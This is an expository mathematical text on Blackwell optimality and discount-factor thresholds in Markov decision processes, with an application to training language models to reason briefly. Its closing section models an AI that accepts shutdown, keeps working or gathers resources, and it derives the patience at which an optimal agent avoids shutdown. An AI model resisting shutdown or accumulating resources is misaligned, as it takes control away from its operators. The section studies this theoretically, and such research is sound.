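Above the last breakpoint, the set of optimal policies stays the same as γ increases to 1. These policies are called Blackwell optimal, and the last breakpoint is called the Blackwell threshold. It is 3/4 for the fork and about 0.79 for the taxi driver. Solving the MDP at any single discount factor between the threshold and 1 gives a Blackwell optimal policy, so it is useful to know how close to 1 the threshold can be.

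### Blackwell optimality and average optimality

An agent that cares only about the long run could maximise its average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. The average ignores everything earned in a finite opening phase, which can make it too coarse. To see this, add two variants of action C to the fork:

- Action D pays −1 now and 4 at every later step.
- Action E pays 1 now, 3 at the next step and 4 at every step after that.

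C, D and E all average 4 per step, so all three are average optimal. D is worse than C at every γ, but it would still be average optimal even with an immediate loss of a million. E gives 1 more than C now and 1 less on the next step, so it is better than C by 1 − γ.

Writing the values as series in the interest rate ρ separates the actions:

| Action | Value | Coefficient of 1/ρ | Constant | Coefficient of ρ |
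|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 3/ρ + 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 4/ρ | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4/ρ − 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| E | 4/ρ + ρ − ρ² + … | 4 | 0 | 1 |

When ρ is tiny, a difference in an earlier column outweighs any difference in the later ones, so we can rank the actions as a dictionary ranks words, by the first column in which they differ. C, D and E tie for the highest value in the first column, the average reward. The second column rules out D, and the third puts E ahead of C, so E is the only Blackwell optimal action.

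We get weaker criteria by comparing coefficients only up to that of ρᵈ. A policy is d-sensitive optimal if no other policy beats it in this comparison. As Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) explain in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, these criteria range from average optimality at d = −1 to Blackwell optimality at d = ∞. In an MDP with n states, d = n − 2 is enough for Blackwell optimality.

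### Two thresholds that are easy to confuse

The usual definition calls a policy Blackwell optimal if it is optimal at every γ from some value onwards. It is tempting to conclude that any policy that is optimal above this value must be Blackwell optimal too. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that this is wrong, and that other papers have made the mistake. Their counterexample has three actions, after which the agent has no more choices:

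- The first pays 1 now, so it is worth 1 at every γ.
- The second pays 0, then 6, then −8, and is worth 6γ − 8γ².
- The third pays 0, then 8/3, then −16/9, and is worth 1 − (16/9)(γ − 3/4)².

The second action is better than the first between γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2. The third is never better than the first, but ties with it at exactly γ = 3/4. The first action is the only Blackwell optimal one, and it is optimal from γ = 1/2 onwards. But solving the problem at γ = 3/4 could give the third action, so the Blackwell threshold is 3/4, not 1/2.

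All Blackwell optimal policies have the same values near γ = 1. These values are ratios of polynomials, so they agree at every γ, and the lower threshold is the same for all of these policies. Between the two thresholds, any other policy can tie with them only at isolated points, so an exact solver can return a policy that isn't Blackwell optimal at only finitely many values of γ. An approximate solver is less safe. At γ = 0.74, the third action is worth 0.9998, and a small numerical error could make it look better than the first. The third action's value falls to 8/9 as γ approaches 1.

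### Why the threshold cannot be too close to 1

Any general bound on the threshold has to assume some restriction on the numbers in the MDP. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of δ at every later step. The second option is worth δ/ρ, so the two are equally good at ρ = δ, which can be as close to 0 as we like. If δ is exactly 0, taking 1 now is best at every γ and there is no breakpoint. An arbitrarily small change in a reward can therefore move the threshold from 0 to almost 1. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, mention this discontinuity as an obstacle to using the threshold when the data are noisy.

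Allamigeon and colleagues rule out such tiny differences by assuming that rewards are integers between −W and W and that every transition probability is a multiple of 1/M. Multiplying all rewards by a common denominator turns fractional rewards into integers without changing the optimal policies.

Under these assumptions, the comparison polynomials in ρ can be given integer coefficients. The threshold is a positive root of one of them. Cauchy's bound on polynomial roots implies that every positive root is at least 1/(2H) if no coefficient is larger than H in absolute value.

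The proof is short. Divide the polynomial by a power of ρ so that its constant term is not 0. This term is an integer, so its absolute value is at least 1. If ρ were below 1/(2H), the other terms would add up to at most

H(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = Hρ/(1 − ρ) < 1

They could not cancel the constant term, so ρ would not be a root.

It remains to bound the coefficients. Allamigeon and colleagues write them as sums over forests, which are sets of arrows between states with at most one arrow leaving each state and no loops. Counting the forests shows that no coefficient exceeds 2WMⁿ⁻¹ · C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋). Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In an MDP with n states, the threshold therefore always satisfies

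ρ ≥ 1 / (4 · W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋))

For five states, probabilities in tenths and rewards of −1, 0 and 1, this bound is 1/(4 × 10⁴ × 20), or 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. The optimal policy therefore no longer changes once γ is within about one part in a million of 1.

Earlier guarantees were much weaker. The next table compares two of them, for this case, with the new guarantee and the worst known example, which the next part describes.

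| Result | Distance from γ = 1 |
|---|---|
| Guarantee of Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) | about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³³ |
| Guarantee of Gaubert and colleagues (2025) | about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Guarantee of Allamigeon and colleagues (2026) | about 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Worst known example | about 10⁻⁴ |

The proofs of the two older guarantees compare all pairs of policies, which leads to polynomials of degree 2n − 1 instead of n − 1. These polynomials are in γ, so the proofs have to bound the roots' distance from 1 rather than from 0, which is harder to do efficiently.

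### A small chance of a permanent prize

In the worst known example, five states form a row. In the first state, the agent can idle for a reward of 0 or try to advance for a reward of −1. Trying moves it to the second state with probability 1/10 and otherwise leaves it in the first. In the second, third and fourth states, the agent has no choice of action and receives 0. It advances with probability 1/10 and falls back to the first state with probability 9/10. Once in the fifth state, it receives 1 at every step forever.

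Each attempt leads straight to the prize with probability 1/10,000. An agent that keeps trying pays 10,000 times on average before it wins, which takes about 11,110 steps. The reduced cost of an attempt, relative to idling, is

−1 + 10⁻⁴ / (ρ(1 + ρ)³)

This is 0 at ρ ≈ 0.0001, or γ ≈ 0.9999. From the first state, always trying is worth about −88 at γ = 0.99 and about 81,000 at γ = 0.99999. Idling is worth 0 in both cases.

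With n states, probabilities of 1/M and a cost of 2W − 1 per attempt, the same construction has a threshold of

ρ ≤ 1 / ((2W − 1)Mⁿ⁻¹)

(When W is above 1, subtracting a constant from every reward brings them all between −W and W.) The factor Mⁿ⁻¹ appears in both this example and the guarantee, so no better guarantee can avoid it. They differ mainly by the binomial coefficient, which grows roughly like 2ⁿ. In the five-state case the gap is a factor of 80. Allamigeon and colleagues consider closing this gap an important open problem. They also show that their limits on the degree and coefficients of the polynomials are essentially the best possible, so progress will need a different idea.

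Unlike the construction based on shortest paths, the example works without enormous or finely tuned rewards. It still depends on M, which partly reflects how precisely we write down the probabilities. If we record them to two decimal places instead of one, M rises from 10 to 100, and the guarantee for five states falls from about 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻¹⁰.

### Deterministic transitions

If nothing is random, M is 1 and the example above no longer gives a threshold close to 1. Such thresholds must then come from the timing of rewards, as they can in the circle of states, which turns a polynomial into an MDP with one decision. Suppose a trip around 11 states gives a reward of −1 on each of the first five moves and +1 on each of the last six. The rewards sum to 1, but the negative ones come first, so the trip beats staying put only when γ is above about 0.967.

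The last change can lie closer to 1 only if the costs and gains nearly cancel in more subtle ways. How close it can lie depends on how close to 1 a root of a polynomial with small integer coefficients can be, which is a hard problem in number theory. For a fixed W, Allamigeon and colleagues prove that 1/ρ is at most about exp(c√n log n) at the threshold. They also construct examples, for infinitely many n, in which it exceeds exp(c′(n log n)^(1/3)), where c and c′ are constants. Nobody knows which growth rate is closer to the true maximum. Both are slower than the exponential growth possible with random transitions.

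The picture improves if average optimality is enough. Each d-sensitive criterion has its own threshold, above which every discounted optimal policy satisfies it. These thresholds rise with d and never exceed the Blackwell threshold. For deterministic MDPs, the guarantee is

ρ ≥ 1 / (4W · C(n+1, min(d+4, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋)))

With 100 states and W = 1, it gives:

| Criterion | Safe value of ρ |
|---|---|
| Average optimality (d = −1) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
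| d = 0 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| d = 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Blackwell optimality, by the general formula | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ |

For average optimality, the safe ρ shrinks only like 1/n³, a rate Zwick and Paterson had already found in 1996. So in a large deterministic MDP, if the optimal policy changes at a breakpoint much closer to 1 than this, the old and new policies must have the same long-run average, and the choice between them concerns only the opening phase.

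When transitions are random, the threshold for average optimality can also lie very close to 1. In the five-state example, idling earns an average reward of 0 in the long run and trying earns 1, so this threshold is also about 0.9999. Allamigeon and colleagues give a guarantee for every d in the random case too, but it still contains Mⁿ⁻¹.

A bound tailored to one MDP can be tighter. Boone (2023), in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, gives one for average optimality and an example in which it is exact. But evaluating it requires knowing the average optimal policies, as Allamigeon and colleagues note. Boone also gives a weaker version that takes polynomial time to compute for ergodic MDPs, in which every policy keeps returning to every state.

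All these guarantees cover the worst case, which may be rare. In 2024, Loff and Skomra proved a bound on the threshold that holds with a certain probability in deterministic games. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) also works with the Blackwell threshold. "Smoothed" means that the running time is averaged over small random changes to the input, so a few finely balanced cases don't determine the result.

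### Computing a Blackwell optimal policy directly

In principle, one can take a γ above the guaranteed bound and solve an ordinary discounted problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik used this to get a polynomial-time algorithm, because the number of digits needed to write γ grows only polynomially. But for 20 states, probabilities in tenths and W = 1, the newer guarantee requires 1 − γ to be about 7 × 10⁻²⁶. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits and would round this γ to 1. Methods whose running time grows like 1/(1 − γ) would also take far too long.

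Alternatively, we can run policy iteration without choosing a number for γ. Each step depends only on which reduced costs are positive and which is the largest. If we keep the reduced costs as ratios of polynomials in ρ, we can determine both for all sufficiently small ρ by looking at the first coefficient that differs. In the original fork, starting from A, the reduced costs are 3/ρ − 3 for B and 4/ρ − 6 for C. C has the larger first coefficient, so the agent switches to C. Relative to C, the reduced costs are 6 − 4/ρ for A and 3 − 1/ρ for B. Both are negative near ρ = 0, so C is Blackwell optimal.

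In the five-state example, the reduced cost of an attempt begins with 10⁻⁴/ρ. The coefficient is tiny but positive, so the method immediately switches from idling to trying. *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions* (Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan, 2025) develops this approach.

An older approach, due to Miller and Veinott, works with the coefficients themselves. It is convenient to discount every reward by one extra step, which multiplies all values by γ and changes no comparison. Write the resulting values of a policy as

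g/ρ + h + kρ + …

where g, h and k are columns with one entry per state. Substituting this into the Bellman equation and matching powers of ρ gives a chain of equations:

1. g = Pg
2. g + h = r + Ph
3. h + k = Pk, and so on in the same pattern.

The first two imply that g is the average reward per step and that h, the bias, measures how much more or less than this average the agent collects in the opening phase. Under an optimal policy, the agent chooses actions in the same order. It first keeps only the actions with the highest expected g in the next state, then those among them with the highest r plus expected h, then those with the highest expected k, and so on.

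In the extended fork, A leads to a state with g = 0, B to one with g = 3, and C, D and E to states with g = 4, so the first step removes A and B. In the second step, C scores 0 + 0 = 0, D scores −1 + 0 = −1 and E scores 1 − 1 = 0, which removes D. In the third step, the next state has k = 0 under C and k = 1 under E, which removes C and leaves E.

Miller and Veinott turned this into a policy improvement algorithm, which *Normalized Markov Decision Chains I; Sensitive Discount Optimality* (1975) extends to a wider class of models. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe a later version by O'Sullivan and Veinott that solves three linear programs for each of n + 1 levels, so it runs in polynomial time. In 2023, Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no public implementation of this version.

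Both direct approaches need exact data, since the next level matters only if policies tie exactly at the current one. Boone and Tuynman study agents that must learn the MDP from samples. In their first example, one policy averages 2 per step and another averages 2 + θ, but the first has the better opening phase. The first is best if θ is 0, and the second is best if θ is even slightly positive. The agent can't establish from any amount of data that θ is exactly 0.

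Their algorithm treats small differences as ties and lowers the tolerance as data accumulate, and its probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to 0. However, they prove that an algorithm can stop in finite time and certify its answer, at any chosen confidence level, only if exactly one policy satisfies the first two levels of the optimality conditions. This holds even if the algorithm only needs to find an average-optimal policy.

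### Is γ = 0.99 patient enough?

Practitioners often set γ to 0.99 and treat the result as a long-run policy. When rewards are −1, 0 or 1, the general guarantee supports this only for deterministic MDPs with at most five states, and for MDPs with at most three states whose transition probabilities are 0, 1/2 or 1.

The last change can lie close to 1 even in a small problem, so the limit does not come only from a cautious bound. The example of the permanent prize has three states and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, and its threshold is at γ ≈ 0.9902. At γ = 0.99, idling is still optimal, although an agent that keeps trying needs only about 110 steps on average to secure a reward of 1 per step forever.

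In most of the examples so far, the last change comes at a much lower discount factor. The thresholds of the fork, the taxi driver and the painting machine are all below 0.84. But one cannot tell from the number 0.99 alone whether an MDP's last change lies below it. For a small model, the direct methods can settle this by producing a Blackwell optimal policy to compare with the policy found at 0.99. For a large one, solving again at γ = 0.999 is a useful check, but even if the two policies agree, the optimal policy may still change at a higher γ.

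A higher threshold matters when γ is used to approximate long-run performance. If γ = 0.99 instead describes how much someone values the future, the policy that is optimal at 0.99 is the right one, even if it isn't Blackwell optimal.

### Training language models to reason briefly

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use the threshold to look for a γ low enough to shorten a language model's reasoning, but not so low that it reduces accuracy. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, and each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a step. A correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected reward without discounting is the model's accuracy. With discounting, a correct answer after K tokens of reasoning is worth γᴷ.

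If p is the accuracy and L the average length of the reasoning behind correct answers, the expected reward for γ near 1 is approximately

p · (1 − (1 − γ)L)

Ayoub and colleagues prove that every Blackwell optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful reasoning. If the set of available policies is finite, discounting does not reduce accuracy when the discount factor is above some threshold less than 1.

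That threshold can be very close to 1. Suppose one policy answers correctly 90% of the time using 300 tokens, and another answers correctly 89% of the time using 200. Their expected discounted rewards are equal when γ¹⁰⁰ = 0.89/0.90, or γ ≈ 0.99989. At γ = 0.99, the less accurate policy's expected discounted reward would be more than twice as large because its answers are shorter.

Ayoub and colleagues also adapt the 2023 bound of Grand-Clément and Petrik to this setting. The bound doesn't help them choose γ, because every possible piece of text counts as a separate state, so they search for the lowest γ at which accuracy on the training problems stays as high as without discounting. They discount only the reward for correctness and count only the reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response, the model sometimes dropped required formatting or shortened the answer itself, for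 example by leaving zeros off a long number.

They trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics problems, comparing the results with undiscounted training in 12 cases. Responses were 13% to 43% shorter. Accuracy rose in nine cases and fell in three, by at most 1.2 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, Qwen2.5 7B's responses shortened from 218 tokens to 170, and its accuracy stayed at 91.1%.

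The method for choosing γ guarantees matching accuracy on the training problems, so the real evidence is the scores on the test problems. Some of the larger gains there rest on few problems. For instance, Phi-4's rise from 14% to 19% on the AIME 2025 competition amounts to fewer than two of the 30 problems. In a separate experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, lowering γ further kept shortening the responses but eventually reduced accuracy.

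## Which assumptions does the finiteness result need?

The proof that there are finitely many breakpoints relies on having finitely many policies to compare, each with a value that is a ratio of polynomials in γ. Both properties depend on assumptions that real problems often violate.

### Finitely many actions

The finiteness result can fail when there are infinitely many actions. Suppose an agent chooses an effort a between 0 and 1 once, and receives a reward of −a²/2 now and a at the next step. The discounted total is γa − a²/2, which is highest at a = γ. Each effort is therefore optimal for only one value of γ, so there is no Blackwell optimal policy. However, choosing a = 1 for every γ would lose only (1 − γ)²/2 compared with the best choice.

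If effort comes only in multiples of 1/k, the optimal policy has k breakpoints, at γ = 1/(2k), 3/(2k), 5/(2k) and so on, and the best effort jumps by 1/k at each. The theorem still holds for large k, but the smooth curve describes the agent's behaviour better.

The drift comes from the curved cost; a continuous choice alone does not cause it. If effort a cost a/2 instead, it would be worth (γ − 1/2)a, so the best effort would be 0 when γ < 1/2 and 1 when γ > 1/2. When rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the action, only the extreme actions need to be considered, and if there are finitely many of those, the original proof applies to them.

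### Finitely many states

With infinitely many states, a policy's value can be an infinite power series in γ that crosses 0 infinitely often as γ approaches 1. In *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013) construct a suitable sequence of rewards from alternating blocks of 0s and 1s, whose lengths are the factorials 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on. If we replace each 0 with −1, we can let the agent choose between staying put for a reward of 0 and moving along an endless chain of states with these rewards.

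Each block is much longer than all earlier blocks together. When the agent's horizon falls well inside a block, that block therefore dominates the total. Multiplying the value of setting off by 1 − γ gives a weighted average reward per step:

| γ | Weighted average reward | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.16 | Stay |
| 0.93 | 0.11 | Set off |
| 0.98 | −0.19 | Stay |
| 0.998 | 0.22 | Set off |
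| 0.9997 | −0.27 | Stay |
| 0.99995 | 0.36 | Set off |

The swings continue forever and eventually come close to −1 and 1, so neither choice is Blackwell optimal. This happens only if the blocks grow quickly. With lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting with a gain, the value of setting off approaches 1/4, and setting off is best at every γ close enough to 1.

In this example, the breakpoints accumulate only at γ = 1. Below any fixed γ < 1 there are finitely many, because a power series with bounded coefficients has finitely many roots there unless it is 0 everywhere. With infinitely many decisions, breakpoints can occur throughout the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose state k offers a choice between a reward of qₖ now and a reward of 1 at the next step, where q₁, q₂, q₃, … list all the rational numbers between 0 and 1. Waiting is better in state k when γ is above qₖ. Since there is a rational number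 between any two discount factors, no two discount factors have the same optimal policy.

### Full observation

An agent that cannot see the state has to act on its beliefs about it, and even a model with a few hidden states can produce infinitely many beliefs. Suppose a device needs to warm up. At each step, if it is not yet ready, it becomes ready with probability 1/2, but the agent cannot see whether this has happened. Starting a ready device gives a reward of 1 at that step and every later one. Starting it too early breaks it, and the agent gets no reward.

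After n steps of waiting, the device is ready with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the plan to wait n steps is worth

γⁿ(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)/(1 − γ)

For n ≥ 1, waiting one step longer is better when ρ is below 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2). There are therefore infinitely many breakpoints, at γ = 2/3, 6/7, 14/15, 30/31 and so on, and a more patient agent waits longer. If the agent could see when the device became ready, it would start it immediately at every γ above 0.

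No plan here is exactly optimal for all γ near 1, but waiting ten steps is within 0.001 of the best possible, on the per-step scale, for every γ close enough to 1. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille prove in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* that for any finite problem and any ε > 0, some strategy is within ε of optimal on this scale for every γ close enough to 1.

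The finiteness result also holds again if the agent has a fixed, finite memory and follows deterministic rules for updating it and choosing actions. There are only finitely many such sets of rules, and each produces a finite Markov chain whose value is a ratio of polynomials in the discount factor.

### No extra constraints

A constraint can force the agent to randomise. Suppose action C in the fork uses one unit of energy at every later step, A and B use none, and the expected discounted energy use may not exceed 2. If the agent chooses C with probability p, its expected discounted use is p(γ + γ² + …) = p/ρ. Above γ = 3/4, where C is better than B, it should choose C with probability 2ρ and B otherwise. This probability falls from 2/3 just above the breakpoint to 0.22 at γ = 0.9 and 0.02 at γ = 0.99.

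The probability of choosing C changes with γ because the constraint depends on γ. If C instead used one unit immediately and the budget were 1/2, the agent would choose C with probability 1/2 at every γ above 3/4.

Part of the theorem still holds when the MDP has K constraints. The set of actions the agent uses changes at only finitely many γ, although the probabilities of those actions can vary between the changes. The linear program for an MDP with n states has n equations, and the constraints add K rows, so an optimal solution needs at most n + K nonzero variables. The agent therefore needs at most K actions beyond one per state. Which actions it uses depends on the signs of finitely many ratios of polynomials in γ, and these signs change at only finitely many γ. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves a similar limit on randomisation when the objective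 and the constraints have different discount factors.

Shwartz and Altman (1991) use a linear program to study how constrained problems depend on γ. They give conditions under which the optimal value is continuous in γ and show that the optimal value and policy for the long-run average are limits of the discounted ones.

### An opponent

The finiteness result also holds for two-player games with perfect information, where one player's gain is the other's loss and only one player acts in each state. Once both players have fixed their policies, the values are again ratios of polynomials, and there are finitely many pairs of policies. Allamigeon and colleagues credit this argument to Liggett and Lippman (1969). They also show that their guarantee on the Blackwell threshold holds for these games, because fixing either player's policy leaves an ordinary MDP for the other.

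If the players move simultaneously, they may have to randomise, and the probabilities can depend on γ. In the Big Match, for example, the agent chooses at each step whether to stop or continue, while the opponent picks left or right. If the agent stops, it gets 1 per step forever against left and 0 forever against right. If it continues, it gets 0 for that step against left and 1 against right.

On the per-step scale, the game is worth 1/2 to the agent. Let x be the probability of stopping. The agent should make the opponent indifferent between left and right:

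x + (1 − x)γ/2 = (1 − x)(1 − γ/2)

This gives x = (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), or about 0.09 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. (*Beyond discounted returns* gives 1 − γ, which is nearly the same for γ close to 1.) The best policy is therefore different for every γ, and none of these policies performs well on the long-run average, because against an opponent who always picks right, the agent eventually stops and then receives 0 forever.

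Robust MDPs, where an adversary picks the worst transition probabilities from a given set, fall between these cases. Grand-Clément and Petrik consider polyhedral sets, which have flat sides and finitely many corners, and an adversary that chooses separately for each state and action. The worst case is then always at a corner. There are finitely many combinations of corners and policies, so the polynomial argument and their bound on the Blackwell threshold still hold.

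The finiteness result can fail when the sets are curved. As γ rises, the worst case can move along the boundary of a set, much as the best effort moved from 0 to 1. *Beyond discounted returns*, a later paper by Grand-Clément, Petrik and Nicolas Vieille, gives a three-state example with two actions whose sets have boundaries that cross infinitely often, so the better action never stops alternating as γ approaches 1.

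Such sets are unlikely in practice. The same work proves that a Blackwell optimal policy exists, and that the Blackwell threshold is below 1, if the sets are "definable", which roughly means that polynomials and exponentials can describe them. Nearly all the sets in use are definable, including balls and sets based on standard measures of distance between probability distributions. Even without this condition, for any ε > 0, some fixed policy is within ε of optimal, per step, for all γ close enough to 1.

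How the adversary chooses matters more than the shape of the set. Suppose it must choose one number p between 0 and 1 for a state, without knowing which of two actions the agent's randomisation will pick:

- The first action pays 1 now and at every later step with probability p, and otherwise nothing.
- The second pays 1 now and nothing after with probability p, and otherwise nothing now and 1 at every later step.

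If the agent picks the first action with probability x, the worst case is the smaller of 1 + x/ρ (at p = 1) and (1 − x)/ρ (at p = 0). For ρ below 1, the best x makes these equal, so x = (1 − ρ)/2. This rises smoothly from 0 at γ = 1/2 towards 1/2 as γ approaches 1, so there is no Blackwell optimal policy, even though the set of possible p is a line segment with only two corners.

In this second kind of robust problem, the agent may also need a policy that changes over time to do well in the long run. *Playing against a stationary opponent (2025)* shows that in some games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, policies that depend only on the current state and the time cannot stay nearly optimal for all γ close to 1. A strategy with a two-state memory is enough in the class of games the paper studies.

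### Indifference to risk

An MDP agent maximises the expected value of S, the discounted sum of rewards, so risk does not matter to it. A common way to include risk aversion is to maximise −ln E[e^(−S)] instead. This penalises variation in S, but much less when the stakes are small.

Suppose that at every step the agent can take 1 for certain or toss a coin for 0 or 3. At step n, counting from 0, discounting multiplies the stakes by γⁿ. The coin toss is better once γⁿ falls below about 0.481. At γ = 0.9 the agent takes the certain 1 for 7 steps and then tosses the coin forever, and at γ = 0.99 it takes the certain 1 for 73 steps before switching. The switching time increases without limit as γ approaches 1, so there are infinitely many breakpoints with just one state and two actions.

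In *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, Pitera and Stettner (2026) explain that the classical proof fails here because optimal policies can depend on time, and there are infinitely many such policies. They present a weaker result for MDPs in which every transition has positive probability. For any fixed step, the rule that the optimal policy uses at that step is optimal for the risk-sensitive long-run average once γ is close enough to 1. In the coin example, this rule is to play safe, although at every γ below 1 the agent always gambles from some step on.

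### Exponential discounting

With the weights 1, γ, γ², …, the relative importance of two future steps stays the same as they come closer, which is why an agent can use the same policy at every age.

The property already fails for a sum of two exponential discount functions. Suppose an agent gives a reward at step t the weight 0.8 × 0.3ᵗ + 0.2 × 0.9ᵗ. If it meets the fork at step 0, it chooses B, as in the earlier mixture of the values for γ = 0.3 and γ = 0.9. If it meets the fork at step 1, the two parts have weights of 0.24 and 0.18. With these weights rescaled to add up to 1, B is worth 15.31 and C is worth 16.41, so the agent chooses C. The γ = 0.9 part's share of the weight keeps growing, so C remains best at every later step. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that for such sums, a policy that ignores time may not be even nearly optimal in a finite MDP.

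Power discounting makes the agent's patience grow without limit. It gives a reward at step t of the agent's life the weight t^(−β), with β above 1. To see the effect on the fork, let S be the total weight of all later steps divided by the weight of the current one. The three actions are then worth 6, 3 + 3S and 4S. Under exponential discounting, S equals 1/ρ, so we can translate each S into an equivalent γ. For β = 2:

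| Step at which the agent meets the fork | S | Equivalent γ | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.39 | A |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.61 | B |
| 3 | 2.55 | 0.72 | B |
| 4 | 3.54 | 0.78 | C |

With exponential discounting, a breakpoint separates agents with different discount factors. Here a single agent passes both breakpoints of the fork, at 1/2 and 3/4, within four steps. Someone who tested it only at step 1 would see it choose A and could wrongly expect the same choice later, because its rewards, environment and discount function stay the same. The weights belong to fixed dates, so the agent's best plan at step 1 already includes choosing C if the fork comes at step 4, and it does not revise that plan later.

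*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested power discounting in a simulation. The agent approximates AIμ, which is like the theoretical agent AIXI but already knows how its environment works. At each step it could take a reward of 4 and return to the start, or move along a path that gave a reward of 1,000 on every sixth move and nothing in between. Over 200 steps, the total reward was 792 for always taking the small reward and 33,000 for always following the path.

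With β = 1.01, the agent took only the small reward for about 100 steps. It then alternated between the large reward and the small one, spending less and less time on the small one until it always followed the path. It earned 15,412 in total.

Lamont and colleagues attribute the change to the agent's growing horizon, but discounting alone cannot explain the first 100 steps. At step 1, the first large reward has a discounted value of 1000 × 6^(−1.01), or about 164, and seven small rewards are together worth about 10, so an exact planner would follow the path from the beginning. The agent chose its actions by a randomised search that looked seven steps ahead, which probably caused the delay. The search also seems to have affected the runs with exponential discounting. With these rewards, the path becomes better than the small reward once γ exceeds about 0.36, but the agent still took only the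 small reward at γ = 0.4.

Lamont and colleagues also tried hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away has weight 1/(1 + κd). These weights depend on the delay and not on the date, so the agent is equally impatient at every age, but its plans can be inconsistent. At κ = 1.8, it planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then set off for the large one, so it never set off.

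## Why can a slightly more patient agent start avoiding shutdown or gathering resources?

The three actions in the fork can represent an AI system's options when its operators are about to switch it off: accept shutdown (A), keep working (B), or gather resources first to earn more reward later (C). An optimal agent accepts shutdown at γ = 0.49, keeps working at γ = 0.51, and gathers resources first above γ = 3/4.

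### The rewards stay the same

| Action | Rewards | Value at γ = 0.49 | at 0.51 | at 0.74 | at 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shut down | 6, 0, 0, 0, … | **6.00** | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| B: keep working | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 5.88 | **6.12** | **11.54** | 12.50 |
| C: gather resources | 0, 4, 4, 4, … | 3.84 | 4.16 | 11.38 | **12.67** |

Each row has one fixed stream of rewards, and only the weights on the later rewards differ between columns. Staying switched on and owning resources are only ways to collect later rewards, which become worth waiting for as γ rises. The agent gets no reward for either one in itself at any γ, and it does not acquire a new goal at γ = 1/2 or γ = 3/4.

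This matters for a dispute about whether AI systems would ever resist being switched off. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) discuss this argument in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, an early version of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, and conclude that their theorems do not support such scepticism. In the fork, the agent at γ = 0.51 avoids shutdown without a survival instinct, because avoiding it has a discounted return of 6.12, compared with 6 for shutting down.

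At γ = 0.51, an agent that accepted shutdown anyway would lose only 2% of the value available to it. For the operators, however, the agent's choice determines whether the system is off or still running.

The example assumes that the agent can choose whether to shut down. If the operators can switch it off whatever it does, B and C no longer lead to endless rewards and the comparison changes. The example also assumes that the agent maximises its reward function, which is a strong assumption about a trained system. Turner's forum post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* explains the theory informally, but in May 2023 Turner added a note calling the post "practically irrelevant to alignment". In the note, Turner stands by the narrow technical claims but objects to how the post describes the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning.

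### How patient must the agent be?

Suppose that shutting down gives a reward of g now and nothing after. If the agent avoids shutdown, it gets nothing for k steps and then c at every step forever. The second stream is worth cγᵏ/(1 − γ), so the two options are equally good when

cγᵏ = g(1 − γ)

For k ≥ 1 and positive g and c, there is exactly one solution between 0 and 1, because the value of the second stream rises continuously from 0 towards infinity as γ goes from 0 to 1. The agent accepts shutdown below this threshold and avoids it above. When k = 1, the threshold is

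γ = g/(g + c)

Only differences between the two streams matter, so we can also read g as the reward the agent gives up now and c as the reward it gains at each later step. For the fork, this gives the known breakpoints, 3/(3 + 3) = 1/2 between A and B and 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4 between B and C. An agent that avoids shutdown or gathers resources here also gives up g now to gain c at each later step, though the values of g and c differ between the two cases.

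The next table shows how the delay affects the threshold when g = 1 and c = 0.25.

| Delay k | Threshold γ | Horizon 1/(1 − γ) | Weight γᵏ of the first later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 5.0 steps | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.873 | 7.9 steps | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.935 | 15.4 steps | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 42.7 steps | 0.09 |

Increasing the delay from 1 step to 20 only triples the horizon at which the agent starts to avoid shutdown. In the last two rows, the horizon is shorter than the delay, so the agent gives up a guaranteed reward now for a stream of rewards that begins beyond its planning horizon. It does this because the stream never ends and its many small discounted rewards add up.

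At γ = 0.9, with the same g and c, the agent avoids shutdown if this delays its rewards by at most 8 steps, and accepts shutdown if the delay is longer. As γ approaches 1, every finite delay eventually becomes worth accepting. Turner and colleagues similarly argue that the complexity of the action needed to prevent shutdown makes no difference to very farsighted agents.

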